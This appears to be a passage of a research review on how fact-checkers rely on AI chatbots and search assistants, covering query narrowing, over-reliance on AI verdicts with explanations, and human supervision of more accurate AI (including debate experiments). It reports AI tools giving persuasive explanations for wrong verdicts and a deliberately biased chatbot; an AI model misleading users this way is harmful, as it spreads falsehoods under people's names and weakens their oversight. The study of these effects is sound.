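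Experience justifies much of the distrust of chatbots. For the EBU's 2025 study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 chatbot answers. DW reported that they found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major factual errors in 20%. But someone who still applies those figures to the best current models will probably reject too many right answers.

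The case that under-reliance is now the larger error rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer accepts half of a chatbot's wrong answers and corrects the rest, but also replaces 10% of its right answers with wrong verdicts.

| Chatbot's right answers (of 1,000) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers replaced by wrong ones | Reviewer's total errors | Errors if the reviewer accepted everything |
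|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 60 | 260 | 400 |
| 750 | 125 | 75 | 200 | 250 |
| 950 | 25 | 95 | 120 | 50 |

As the chatbot improves, this reviewer has fewer chances to accept a wrong answer and more chances to reject a right one. Once the chatbot is right more than about 83% of the time, the reviewer makes more errors by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones, and does worse than someone who accepts every answer.

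The rates in this example are invented, and no one appears to have measured the real ones for professional fact-checkers using current chatbots. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives, which would put them below 83%. On simpler claims, or with a system like Caulfield's agent, accuracy may be well above that. Even within one newsroom, the larger error could therefore be trusting the chatbot too little on a routine claim and too much on a new piece of propaganda.

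Accepting a wrong answer can spread a falsehood under a fact-checker's name, while rejecting a right one often only wastes time, because the fact-checker may reach the same answer by another route. But when rejecting a right answer leads to a wrong verdict, the mistake can be hard to discover. Caulfield noticed PolitiFact's mistake only because he was looking for an AI error to show students.

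## Do search assistants narrow the evidence a fact-checker looks for?

A fact-checker can doubt an assistant's answer and still be influenced by it, because the answer affects where she looks next. Claim detectors can narrow which claims get checked. Once a claim has been chosen, a search assistant can narrow the evidence about it in four ways: by wording the query, by selecting the sources that appear, by giving a verdict before the user has read any evidence, and by making the search feel finished.

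The length of a search doesn't determine how narrow it is. A single table from a statistics office can settle a claim that ten news stories based on one press release cannot.

### One claim, two searches

Suppose a politician says that immigration has doubled in two years. In this invented example, the national statistics office has published the following figures.

| | Two years ago | Last year, first estimate | Last year, revised |
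|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 200,000 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Departures | 150,000 | 160,000 | 175,000 |
| Net migration | 50,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |

One fact-checker starts from this table and sees that arrivals rose by 30%. Net migration, which is arrivals minus departures, doubled in the first estimate but rose by only 70% in the revised one. The claim is wrong on both measures, and she can also explain that the politician probably got it from the first estimate.

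Her colleague asks an assistant whether immigration has doubled. The assistant searches for "net migration doubled", so the results contain little about arrivals. It selects three news stories, all from the week of the first estimate. Its summary begins with "Yes" and gives the figures 50,000 and 100,000. The colleague opens the statistics office's original press release to check these figures, finds both, and has no reason to look for a revision. He now has an answer, three links and official confirmation, so he stops searching and rates the claim mostly true.

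The fact-checker can truthfully tell an interviewer that he checked the assistant's answer against a primary source, but he made the mistake of looking only for the numbers the assistant had given him.

### How people word questions to a chatbot

People may ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people in the United States to research a disputed topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. They randomly assigned each person a conventional search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic.

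For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that provided links. Adding links to the chatbot made no real difference to how one-sided the queries were.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Chatbot users sent about 3.5 queries each, so the 15-point effect amounts to roughly half a query per person. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when participants later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search engine users for the article they already agreed with.

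Search engine users could also be selective about which articles they opened, and on average they clicked on 4.48 that supported their view and 3.28 that opposed it. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that supported their view and 79 seconds reading those that opposed it. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot makes people's questions more one-sided, but not that it makes everything they read more one-sided.

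In a second experiment, the researchers biased a chatbot towards each user's own view. The difference between favourable and unfavourable queries was 43 points among its users, compared with 16 among users of a neutral chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how biased they rated their chatbots. Similarly, a fact-checker who suspects a politician of exaggerating about immigration might ask why the claim is false, get an agreeable answer, and ask more questions of the same kind.

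The participants were lay people researching political opinions, while professionals who test factual claims may word their questions more carefully. Participants also wrote all the queries themselves, but an assistant that rewrites a question before searching, as in the immigration example, could narrow the search even if the user's question was neutral.

### Primary sources and what automated systems use

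P3, the Polish fact-checker who wanted readers to be able to trace every step, gave Warren and colleagues the example of migration statistics to show how he looks for primary sources. His team would go to migration officials, and perhaps ask them for a statement, instead of citing a news report. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing related news articles because "media will provide interpretation".

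Fact-checkers also compare sources. The director of a Polish organisation described checking a dataset's methods, whether it covered the right period, and whether anyone had modified it. In the immigration example, both the statistics office's estimates are genuine, and a fact-checker discovers the problem only by comparing them.

According to Warren and colleagues, automated fact-checking systems often rely on secondary sources such as news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks, partly because primary sources are harder for software to process. The systems also tend to classify each document separately as supporting or contradicting the claim. If such a system followed the majority of documents, three news stories reporting an initial estimate would outweigh one official table with the revised figure.

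Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested this kind of vote on 611 claims for which a Google search had returned documents on both sides. A language model answered from each passage alone, and the majority of its answers decided the verdict. With Llama 3.1, the method was right on 79.9% of the claims, but 79.5% of the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been right almost as often. Telling the models about each source's reliability generally improved their results.

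The models in that test date from 2024. An agent like Caulfield's, which spent a night comparing photographs and old interviews, does much more than count votes, so the gap between how people and software handle evidence has probably shrunk. Some evidence also suggests that assistants don't always favour secondary sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that government websites made up 6% of the sources in Google's AI summaries, compared with 2% in standard results. News websites made up 5% of both. The types of search that produce a summary may explain part of the difference, because people who ask full questions may want official information more often.

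An assistant could also help by describing how reliable each source is, because people often misjudge this. Annotators whom Ge and colleagues asked to rate the sources in their collection trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, considered unreliable.

Ge and colleagues also tested giving people descriptions of the sources. Four language technology researchers each judged ten claims with conflicting evidence. They were right 49.5% of the time without descriptions, 50.3% with descriptions based on the website's ratings, and 48.5% with AI-generated descriptions added to those. Ge and colleagues concluded that the generated descriptions tended to mislead people. But each condition had no more than 40 judgements, so changing a single answer would move the accuracy by at least 2.5 points, more than the whole difference between conditions.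 The test is too small to show whether such descriptions help or mislead.

### When the answer comes before the evidence

If people see an answer first, they may look for a page that agrees with it and stop there. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a study in which 199 lay people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Every question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

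Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. Visiting more of these websites did not predict greater accuracy. The researchers attribute this to participants anchoring on the chatbot's answer and therefore treating a single page that agreed with it as enough.

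This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because everyone saw the chatbot's answer first. Another explanation is that an ordinary search could easily turn up a page that supported the error, because the researchers had taken the wrong answers from common misleading search results. The outdated news stories about immigration could also mislead someone who had never used an assistant.

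An early verdict does not always stop people from examining the evidence. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, 22 apparently non-professional users opened a chart-building tool 55 times after the software had given its verdict. Three of the five people who judged a claim that the data could not settle labelled it unverifiable, although the software never did. However, the data was in the same window and participants were explaining their reasoning aloud to researchers, so checking was easier and more expected than usual.

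Participants did less well with misleading claims, agreeing with the researchers' verdict in 15 of 29 cases, while the software agreed in 12. Most of the mistakes involved a claim that correctly said dramas had the highest average rating, but concluded from this that audiences universally prefer serious stories. Confirming the statistic could not reveal the error, just as confirming the net migration figure does not show that immigration doubled.

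### Using a chatbot to check itself

Some people may check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send messages to the one in front of them and less likely to visit other AI tools or ordinary websites. The researchers concluded that these participants were using the chatbot to verify its own answer. They inferred this from the number of messages, and their analysis did not separate attempts to verify an answer from other questions.

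Participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent more messages than they usually did. The researchers prepared the chatbot's opening answers in advance, sampling until they had both a right and a wrong one. But the live chatbot could search the web again, so a user who questioned a wrong answer had some chance of getting a better one.

A chatbot repeating its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and when asked again, it repeats all 80 right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 96 repeated answers, 17% are wrong, hardly better than the original 20%. If an independent source instead confirmed 64 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, only 3% of the confirmed answers would be wrong, but the user would have 34 unconfirmed answers to investigate instead of four.

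A different chatbot is a more independent check, but both may rely on the same news stories. People in the experiment who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. Consulting a second AI tool may therefore be a habit of people who are good at these questions rather than the reason they answer correctly.

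### When a search feels finished

People can also stop searching too early when a tool gives them a complete answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to find which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave participants either a search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very outdated.

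People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per comparison and ran 1.9 queries, while those with the search engine took 3.4 minutes and ran 2.5 queries. On four routine comparisons, the AI group was about as accurate as the search engine group despite their shorter searches. For the fifth, the researchers chose a car whose cargo space the tool often got wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group. The difference of 46 percentage points measures over-reliance on the tool.

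According to the query logs, 30 of the 51 people in the AI group ran just one query on the last comparison, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and followed it. Most of the 23 had pasted the task instructions into the tool, while the seven who got the right answer had reworded them. All 11 people who ran four or more queries chose correctly. The wrong cargo figure was implausibly small for a large car, but nobody who saw it asked about it again.

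The workers received a fixed payment with no bonus for accuracy, so they had less reason to keep searching than a fact-checker whose name will appear on an article. A warning could also make people search further. In a second experiment, some participants saw the model's low-confidence numbers in red. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison on an item the tool was likely to get wrong, 15 of 31 who saw the highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with two of 19 who did not see it.

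Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in everyday browsing when it tracked 900 US adults in March 2025 and compared their Google searches with and without an AI summary.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a standard search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These differences don't show that the summaries caused people to stop. Google produces summaries more often for long queries and questions, and some of these have simple answers that need no further reading. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, modelled differences between queries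 and users but still reports that the data cannot establish cause.

Fact-checkers say they open the sources an assistant cites, which would make them very different from the people Pew tracked. But someone can open every cited source and still stop too early, as the colleague in the immigration example did. It matters more whether fact-checkers look for sources the assistant did not cite.

### How an assistant can widen a search

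An assistant can also find evidence that a fact-checker would not have thought to look for. If most of the recent immigrants came from one country, that country's emigration records could provide an independent check on the arrivals figure. A fact-checker who doesn't know the language could ask an assistant to find them. Someone who checked only her own country's statistics office would miss these records, so her search would be narrower.

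Some professionals already use AI this way. A participant in Wolfe and Mitra's study had a model write queries in unfamiliar languages, and the Polish director whom Warren and colleagues interviewed built custom versions of ChatGPT to extract evidence from large files. Such tools could make it practical to search years of parliamentary records for a single promise, which few newsrooms have time to do by hand.

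But a fact-checker who cannot read a foreign source still needs someone to confirm what it means. Tools are weaker in languages other than English, so they may also be least reliable where fact-checkers most need help finding evidence. Some evidence is not online. When the Ukrainian journalist could not verify a number herself, she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. An assistant might suggest experts to call, but a fact-checker who already feels finished is unlikely to call them.

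Asking an assistant for opposing evidence might help too. Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that argued against their existing view. These people asked questions about as one-sided as those of people with a neutral chatbot, but wrote less one-sided essays. Their supporting sentences outnumbered opposing ones by 16 percentage points, compared with 35 in the neutral group, a difference on the border of statistical significance. This suggests that an assistant can broaden what people write even if it doesn't change what they ask.

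### How to test this with professionals

No published study seems to have logged which sources professional fact-checkers consult with and without a search assistant, though the software to do this exists. *SearchLog* (Spina and Trippas, 2026) describes a browser extension that records people's queries, the ranking of their search results, any AI summaries they see, the pages they visit and how long they stay.

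Researchers could recruit 60 professional fact-checkers and give each 12 claims. Independent experts would establish the right answers in advance and list the sources that settle each claim. Each fact-checker would check four claims with ordinary search, four with an assistant that answers immediately, and four with the same assistant after first searching without it for ten minutes. Assigning the claims at random would keep easy claims from ending up mostly in one condition.

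Some of the assistant's answers would be wrong or leave out a decisive source. For other claims, the decisive source would be in a foreign language or a large archive, so the experiment could also detect whether the assistant widens the search. The main measure would be how often people found a decisive source. Counting pages would be misleading because several news stories can repeat the same press release.

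Testing further versions of the assistant could separate the causes of narrowing. One would only suggest queries, and another would only list selected sources. A third would give its verdict and list what it had not searched, to see whether that list keeps people from ending their search too early.

Each of the three main conditions would include 240 checks. If fact-checkers found a decisive source 80% of the time with ordinary search, that number would probably be enough to detect a drop to 65% with the assistant, but not a drop to 75%. Fact-checkers who know researchers are recording them may search more thoroughly than usual, so the experiment could underestimate how much an assistant narrows their searches on a busy news day.

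## Which ways of presenting AI advice lead people to repeat its errors?

An AI tool that has searched for evidence can show its user a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score, a list of quotations, or all of these. In the experiments so far, people repeated the tool's errors most often when it gave a verdict with an explanation, and least often when it showed only evidence or presented arguments for both sides. Nearly all the participants were lay people recruited online.

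### The Google DeepMind experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of how people can supervise AI systems that are often more accurate than they are. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and the study used their majority vote as the correct answer.

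The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web repeatedly for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations, and gave a verdict on it.
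5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the score was 61%. These scores were fairly well calibrated.

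The human raters came from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. They were not fact-checkers, but they completed a short tutorial and a quiz first. Individual raters who did their own research online were correct on 75.1% of the sentences, while the AI alone was correct on 87.7%.

People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (62% or less). A majority vote of human raters got 71.3% of these right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers therefore gave these sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638. The AI got about 1,513 of its sentences right and people about 200 of theirs, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

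### Ten ways of showing the same search

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 routed sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided new sessions among ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the assistant. Another saw only the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

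| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row, given that the AI was right about 60.5% of the sentences.

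Seeing only the evidence helped raters by eight percentage points when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right but lost about 16 when it was wrong, because they relied on it too much.

Adding a confidence score did not remove the over-reliance, even though every sentence in this set had a low score. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasons. Raters who saw only the overall verdict did somewhat worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

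Search results alone made almost no difference (68.7% overall), so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have been what helped. The finding that evidence helps is weaker than the finding that wrong verdicts with reasoning do harm, which had a p-value below 0.001. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would do this well by chance almost one time in five. Evidence also did not perform significantly better than most of the other forms.

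The form of assistance that produces the highest average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On the routed sentences, the gains and losses from verdicts with reasoning nearly cancelled out. If they were the same elsewhere, verdicts with reasoning would produce higher accuracy on average than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, but users would still repeat more of the AI's errors. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers should test a form of assistance on the items people will review, which may be much harder than the average item.

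Warnings did not prevent the over-reliance. Every assisted group learned in the tutorial that the assistant could make mistakes, and saw a note beside each verdict that it could be incorrect.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from repeating the AI's errors either. In a further test, raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right earned a bonus that doubled their hourly pay. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they evidently tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. This is some evidence that people don't follow a machine only to save effort. It fits better with overtrust, the explanation Parasuraman and Manzey favoured, although a larger reward might have had more effect.

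Every form of assistance also made raters slower. Those who saw only search results took the longest, and evidence added more time than some of the other forms. Such a tool might therefore improve a newsroom's accuracy on hard claims without saving time.

### What changed as raters gained practice

To measure how much evidence helped the whole system, the researchers collected more ratings from people who were shown evidence and again took majority votes on the routed sentences. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no assistance.

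Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed to the high score. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the evidence-assisted session was open to everyone who had taken part before.

A later wave makes this more plausible. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard ones they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% for the unassisted group in the ten-way comparison. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw all the assistance, including verdicts and confidence scores, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unassisted raters.

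| Who decided the 280 hard sentences in the later wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

One explanation is that as raters improved with practice, they could find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotations added little, while following its wrong verdicts did more harm. But the researchers did not assign some people to practise and others not to. The unassisted score may also have risen because less capable raters dropped out between waves.

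If practice explains the change, a newsroom could test a tool on new staff, find that it helps, and still be using it a year later when it has started to do harm. The newsroom would need to keep measuring how well its staff do without the tool.

### Retrieved passages and generated explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 Prolific workers to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

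The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. Some saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation generated by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) from the same passages. A contrastive version showed two explanations side by side, one supporting the claim and the other refuting it. The verdict in the single explanations was right 78% of the time.

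| What people saw | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT explained correctly | Accuracy on claims it explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations were much faster to use, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did 14 points worse than people who saw only the claim, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that some needed more attention.

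Adding passages to the explanation did not stop people from repeating ChatGPT's errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. Those who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages and were still influenced by the explanation. The DeepMind raters who over-relied on verdicts with reasoning could also see all the evidence. A tool that shows its sources beneath a verdict may therefore have quite different effects from one that shows only the sources.

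The groups were small, and with about four or five wrong explanations per person, each figure in the last column rests on only about 70 judgements. People who saw only the claim had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas the unassisted DeepMind raters could search the web. The experiment by Si and colleagues therefore compares explanations with guessing and with reading selected passages, but not with people doing their own research.

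### Why a verdict with reasons is so persuasive

People who followed wrong explanations most often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. An explanation gives readers a verdict on the claim they have to judge, and its reasons make it feel as though someone has already checked the evidence. Readers who see only the passages have to work out what they imply, and may notice a date or number that the AI misread.

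A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right if the tool can explain wrong verdicts almost as convincingly. Suppose a tool is right 78% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right verdicts and 85% of its wrong ones. Of the verdicts with convincing explanations, 80% are right. A convincing explanation should therefore raise a reader's confidence by only two percentage points, but it will probably raise it by much more.

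People may also look for the wrong signs of quality. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features that led people to trust an explanation differed from those that predicted a right answer. Overall, the teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues concluded that a warmer conversational style also nudged people to trust the AI when they were uncertain.

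An AI's explanation can also expose its mistake. Of the people who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, about 41% had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. One participant said the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

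This protection has probably weakened. Current models contradict themselves far less often than GPT-3.5 did, so they are likely to give more coherent reasons for the errors they still make. They also make fewer errors. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model to find out which change matters more.

### Studies that found less over-reliance

Studies of older fake-news detectors provide less evidence on this question than some summaries suggest. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) showed 180 US participants political headlines that an automated fact-checker had labelled true or false. Most also saw one of five kinds of explanation. Only one kind, a chart of how strongly each word pushed the prediction towards true or false, significantly raised people's agreement with the label, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. Agreement scores were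 also more uniform with this chart and a similar one, and the researchers took this as a sign that people relied on the explanations.

Lim and Perrault's experiment is evidence that some explanations increase reliance, but only indirect evidence about over-reliance. They scored agreement by comparing people's answers with the truth, and reported no separate result for wrong labels. More uniform answers could mean that people followed the labels more, but following a correct label is not an error. Warren and colleagues, in their interview study, nevertheless describe the experiment as showing that explanations made people over-rely on incorrect predictions.

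*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) found that explanations did not significantly increase people's agreement with the AI assistant. One type made people trust the assistant less because it showed that the assistant's judgments were based only on keywords. Explanations that expose a crude method give people a good reason to be cautious, which a fluent paragraph written to support a verdict rarely does.

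*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is the most important recent challenge to the DeepMind result. It reports an experiment with 208 lay people, who each saw eight claims from professional fact-checks, with an AI's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

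| Explanation shown | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong predictions, even though people who saw explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. The explanations pointed to specific parts of the documents, and some participants said they spotted errors by comparing the two. Easy access to the evidence probably mattered as well. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked links to evidence on other websites.

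However, every participant saw a verdict. The experiment shows that adding reasons to a verdict need not do further harm, but it cannot show whether people would have made fewer errors without the verdict, which is how the DeepMind raters did best. Choosing to do more research also took participants no extra time, whereas a fact-checker who chooses it has less time for other claims. The researchers had added that option after early participants judged the claims from the evidence and largely ignored the AI.

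Easy access to evidence also created a problem, because some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so a wrong figure from a poor source could have been more persuasive than a careful account without numbers.

### What happens when the AI argues both sides

In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters a full argument for each of the two opposing verdicts removed their over-reliance on the AI, but it also removed the benefit of the AI's help. These raters did about as well as unassisted raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the unassisted raters' 67.3%.

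When an AI gives a single verdict, the reader learns which answer it favours, which helps her if the AI is right and misleads her if it is wrong. When the AI instead presents an argument for each side, she doesn't learn which answer it favours, so she benefits only if she recognises the better argument. If both seem equally good, the extra reading hasn't helped her decide.

An example from Si and colleagues shows why it can be difficult to judge a claim by reading AI arguments for and against it. The false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, while its argument for the claim repeated that he was third. Nothing in the two texts revealed which number was made up, so a reader would have to look up the rankings, which could be done in a minute.

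In that experiment, people still did better with opposing arguments than with the claim alone, partly because ChatGPT was bad at arguing for the wrong side. In about 27% of the explanations people gave for their decisions, they said both arguments pointed to the same answer. A more capable model would probably argue more convincingly for a false claim.

Jain and colleagues also suggest less fundamental reasons for their result. They had not trained their model to argue both sides, and the two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of assistance, so raters may have ignored them.

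*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The researchers recorded what people believed before each debate to separate the debate's effect from what people already knew. People corrected their judgements, and those who were less confident at first benefited more. Debate may therefore work better than the earlier DeepMind result suggests, at least when the arguments are good and readers engage with them.

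Another option is to offer alternatives without fully arguing for each. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested Top-2 assistance, which apparently shows people the AI's two leading answers. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, Top-2 assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Showing evidence had the same pattern of effects in the DeepMind experiment, but the AI was right on only 46 of the 122 items in the Top-2 test.

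### Can evidence mislead people without a verdict?

The DeepMind result does not show that misleading evidence is harmless. Jain and colleagues classified each sentence by whether the AI's final verdict was right, which they acknowledge is a limitation of their measure. An AI can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in Europe. The assistant finds one quotation confirming the date and another describing a longer bridge from 1928, but overlooks the second and rates the sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quotations can easily get the right answer. In the study, this would count as a case where the AI was wrong and evidence did no harm, even though the evidence was good. If the assistant had found only a tourist brochure that repeated the mistake, the same rater might well have accepted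 the sentence.

The 64.0% accuracy of evidence-assisted raters on the AI's errors is an average over sentences with good evidence and sentences with bad evidence, so the evidence could have helped on some and hurt on others. Separating the two would require judging whether each set of quotations, by itself, pointed to the right answer. The comparison with verdicts is also slightly unfair, because raters in the evidence group never saw the AI's mistakes that defined this category of sentences.

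Si and colleagues come closer to measuring this. For 18.5% of their claims, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked some of the information needed to reach the right answer. All the groups that saw passages or explanations were less accurate on those claims, and the drop was large for people who had only the passages. Some of these claims may have been harder anyway. But people with passages were more confident than people with explanations, even when they were wrong, so reading real sources may have made them too sure of answers the sources could not support.

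In the immigration example, removing the verdict would have forced the fact-checker to draw his own conclusion, but from the same incomplete evidence.

### Higher accuracy at every level of education

The studies above focus on what happens when the AI is wrong. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance helps overall, using 140 Chinese news claims and 48 people with four levels of education. Some participants worked alone, and others had the search engine Baidu, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web search. The table averages the results for claims from before and after GPT-4o's training cutoff.

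| Education | Alone | Baidu | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 60.0% | 70.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Middle school | 66.0% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Undergraduate | 72.0% | 81.0% | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| Master's | 72.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 87.2% |

GPT-4o raised accuracy at every education level, and most for the least educated. On its own, it judged 74.5% of the claims correctly. With its help, the elementary school group did only slightly better than that, which is roughly what would happen if they accepted most of its answers. The master's students did much better than the model, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers.

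However, the master's students did just as well with the search engine Baidu. It was slightly ahead for master's students on the older claims and for undergraduates on the newer ones, although Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4o consistently beat it. Each figure comes from only three people, so one unusually good or careless participant could change which tool scored higher.

The study also does not separate the claims GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong, so large gains could hide over-reliance. Suppose the master's students would have been right about 73% of both kinds of claim without help. If GPT-4o raised their accuracy to 95% on the claims it got right and lowered it to 51% on the others, their overall score would still be about 84%, as in the table.

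## Do experience, training and editorial review protect against wrong advice?

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people, and professionals may be harder to mislead. The few studies that include journalists suggest that experience makes people less likely to follow a tool's wrong answer, but some journalists still do. Newsrooms can add safeguards such as training and a second reader, though researchers have tested few of these on fact-checkers.

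### Journalists and lay people using the same tool

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues gave the same eight news items to 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. Participants rated how truthful each item was, saw an AI system's rating, and then rated the item again. The researchers had simulated the AI and deliberately made it wrong about two items, rating one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

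Some participants saw only the AI's rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages with a readability score or a short written explanation.

| | Accuracy before seeing the AI's rating | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
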